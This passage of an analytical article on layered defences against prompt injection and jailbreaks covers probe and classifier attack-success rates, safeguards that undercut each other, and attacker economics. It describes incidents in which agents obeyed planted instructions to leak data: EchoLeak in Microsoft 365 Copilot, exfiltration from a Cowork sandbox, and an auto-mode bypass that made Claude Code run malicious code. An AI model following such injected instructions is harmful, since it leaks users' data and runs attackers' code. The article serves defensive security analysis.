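The probes cut the success rate of a single attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but they hardly affected an attacker with 200 attempts, who still broke 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without them. Anthropic considers this test highly favourable to attackers, because real ones rarely know the exact task or get 200 attempts without being noticed. But Gray Swan didn't retrain Shade against the newest models, so an attacker who could practise on the finished product might do better.

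The probes reduced successful attacks by 80% for Opus 5 but by only 19% for Sonnet 5. The same 80% reduction would have lowered Sonnet 5's attack success rate from 19.47% to about 4%. Sonnet 5 had already resisted most of the attacks, and those that succeeded against it may also have been good at evading the probes. Or the probes may simply have worked less well on that model. Either way, an owner can't apply the reduction measured on one model to another.

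Results also go out of date quickly when attackers improve. VentureBeat reported that in a restricted coding environment, an attack on Opus 4.6 had failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. In the September tests, the weaker version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against the newer Opus 5. The stronger version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model on the same 40 scenarios.

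The figures were much better for agents that use a web browser. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), while none succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that checks the agent's actions. The probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions, so there is some reason to expect them to fail in different circumstances.

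But the browser attacks were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused without being adapted to auto mode. The test also contained only 110 scenarios. Even if auto mode failed in 2.7% of similar scenarios, a test of that size would find no failures about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that auto mode stops most attacks of this kind, but weak evidence of how well it would stop attacks designed to beat it.

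### When one safeguard weakens another

Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to another model. Requests flagged for suspected hacking go to the older Opus 4.8, which proved easier to hijack.

In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 were redirected to the older Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so attacks on Opus 4.8 must have worked roughly nine times out of ten. The two groups of requests were different, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted all the attacks that worked on Opus 4.8. Still, a protection against malicious users sent most of the requests to a model that strangers could manipulate.

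The problem varied between tests. On a separate set of Gray Swan attacks, the success rate was about 0.06% when the older model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers affect one another. Developers have to test the complete product to find problems like this, because multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards assumes that adding a layer never makes the others worse.

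### Figures that cannot be compared

The separate Gray Swan set contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

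These results are a reasonable sign that Anthropic's models resist these particular attacks well, but they are not a ranking of finished products. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their misuse classifiers on and their prompt injection probes off. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protections. A customer of any of these companies could be better or worse protected than the figures suggest.

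Figures for the same model also changed between reports. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and a chart gave 2.8% for Fable 5. Both rates had more than doubled by September, but the models hadn't necessarily become weaker. Gray Swan had added scenarios and hundreds of attacks. Anthropic had also stopped reporting results for models that competitors had recently targeted, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the rest. Someone comparing one model's July figure with another's September figure could easily choose the less secure model.

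A single setting can change how often attacks succeed. On the harder coding test, letting Sonnet 5 reason before answering cut the attack success rate from 40.30% to 19.47%. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed Claude models to reason, and it corrected the later results.

The other large developers' figures can't be compared with the 12.80% for Fable 5.1 to decide which company's product is safer, because they measure different things. OpenAI's attack success rate of less than 4% for GPT-5.6 came from one of its own tests. Google DeepMind's rate of less than 1% for recent Gemini models came from reused competition attacks, and its researchers got far higher rates with their own teams of AI agents.

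A model can also improve against one kind of attacker and get worse against another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model to customers as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model reports similar or better results on every injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. An owner worried about dishonest users would therefore judge the model differently from one worried about malicious instructions in strangers' emails.

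### Products whose layers failed

Security researchers have bypassed the defences of several products with layered protection. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email that later caused Copilot to leak internal data. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

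Three protections failed together. A filter meant to detect injected instructions missed the email, a second filter meant to remove links to outside websites missed a link, and a restriction on where the browser could send requests had an exception that the researchers could use. Human oversight played no part because nobody asked the employee to approve anything. The researchers reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft repaired it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install an update. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. The harm was limited because honest people found the flaw first and Microsoft could fix it centrally.

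VentureBeat described a demonstration of data theft from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer. Cowork runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. The model followed a planted instruction, and the files then left through a connection that the sandbox allowed. The connection was allowed on the assumption that an attacker couldn't use a trusted destination. The sandbox could still limit which files were at risk, because the user chooses which folders to share.

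In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that with a well-trained model, probes and auto mode together, the success rate of prompt injection "drops to ~0" (quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*).

In late August, about two weeks after auto mode started to become the default in Claude Code, Willison wrote about an attack that got past it. According to SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a digest of AI-written summaries, the attack worked 80% of the time and made the agent run malicious code. One summary adds that auto mode blocked commands meant to clean up afterwards, so the safeguard that let the attack through may also have hindered the repair.

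The 80% figure comes from one good attack that someone developed and ran repeatedly, whereas Anthropic's near-zero figure came from many attacks that nobody had adapted to auto mode. Both results can therefore be right, and the 80% doesn't apply to all attacks on Claude Code. For a company that leaves programming agents running overnight, however, one attack that works 80% of the time is enough to cause serious damage.

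The digest recommends containing the agent by running it in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and keeping passwords, keys and personal files out of its reach. Malicious code may still run, but there is much less for it to steal. As the Cowork case showed, any connections left open need as much scrutiny as the ones the owner closes.

People sometimes disagree about whether a defence has failed. Shortly after Fable 5 came out in June, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim, saying that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. SecurityWeek also reports that a wider review found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

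The company's distinction is sensible, since these layers are meant to prevent serious harm, not to block every forbidden sentence. But Anthropic, which judged the outputs harmless, also sells the product. A review of past use also misses any misuse that its methods can't detect.

### Can defenders make attacks too expensive?

If no set of layers stops every attack, defenders can try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth. The best evidence that this is possible comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

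At 100 dollars an hour, the extra time would raise the cost of an expert's work from about 17 dollars to 700. That could stop someone who is merely curious, and a person without the experts' skills might need far longer or never succeed. But only some models showed this gain, and an attacker who doesn't need a particular model can choose the weakest.

In Anthropic's coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the reduction looks less impressive as an increase in cost. An attacker needs 7.8 attempts per success on average instead of 1.8. If an attempt costs 10 cents, a success costs 78 cents instead of 18, and the extra 60 cents would deter few thieves. The probes help more when each attempt risks exposing the attacker, because eight attempts give the company more chances to notice than two.

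These figures leave out the cost of developing an attack, which the attacker can spread over many victims. If development costs $F$ and the attack works on $m$ victims before the company blocks it, the earlier formula, with $c$ for the cost of each attempt, becomes

$$\frac{F}{m} + \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose an expert spends 700 dollars' worth of time developing an attack, and the company blocks it after ten victims. With the same 10-cent attempts and 12.80% success rate, each victim costs the attacker 70.78 dollars. Almost all of this is the cost of development, so a company that responds quickly can make small thefts unprofitable.

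Quick repairs deter attackers much less when new attacks are cheap to develop. If an AI system can develop the attack for 7 dollars, the attacker's cost per victim falls to 1.48 dollars, with the company responding just as fast as before. Even if the company blocked the attack after a single victim, the cost would be only 7.78 dollars.

The 7-dollar figure is invented, but automated attackers already work. The UK institute used one to get past the input classifier for GPT-5, and Shade broke nearly every scenario in Anthropic's coding test. These attackers still needed many queries, and sometimes training on the exact tasks, which a company can make harder to obtain. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses first, as OpenAI does. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, while defenders have to repair the product without ruining it for ordinary users.

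Attackers who don't seek profit, such as a hostile state or a group that wants a chemical weapon, will give up only if the attack costs more than they can afford, takes too long or requires skills they don't have. A terrorist may not know how to find a jailbreak, but may need only one, which someone else could find and share.

Developers therefore add protections that don't depend on the attacker's budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists several meant to reduce the risk of the model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon: real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, payments to people who report weaknesses, threat intelligence, ways to respond quickly to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic judges that these measures make the risk of catastrophe "low but still not negligible". It doesn't give a precise probability,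 and tests of separate layers wouldn't support one.

### Restricting or withholding a model

Anthropic gives some customers access that it denies to others. In June 2026, it released two versions of the same class of model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Mythos 5 went at first to selected partners, while the public got Claude Fable 5, with extra precautions that Anthropic said were imperfect and sometimes hindered legitimate work.

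The company continued this arrangement in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, and that Fable's strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Checking customers reduces the number of people who can try to misuse the less restricted version. It doesn't protect those customers from prompt injection, where the attacker is a stranger whose text reaches an honest customer's agent. A hospital could pass every check and its agent could still read a malicious email, so the agent would need the same limits on files and messages as any other user's.

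A developer's last resort is to withhold the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause applies to models after Fable 5.2, which had come out three weeks earlier.

Withholding a model is the only measure here that stops the public from misusing it through the company's products without relying on a filter to catch them. The model's weights could still be stolen, and people inside the company or with special access could still misuse it. The pause also has a downside, because a model that could help an attacker write malicious code could help many more people fix their own code. Attackers can also use other developers' models, so withholding benefits the public most if those models are less capable or equally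 well protected.

Whether to release a model depends on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities and how bad the worst outcome could be. If a new model gives attackers little help beyond what an older one offers, withholding it prevents little harm. If it could provide the expertise an attacker lacks to build a biological weapon, even a very small failure rate in its safeguards may be too high, since millions of people could try and a single success could be catastrophic.

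Most owners face the same choice on a smaller scale and can make it separately for each permission. For example, a company that isn't willing to lose its payroll data can keep its email assistant without connecting it to the payroll system.
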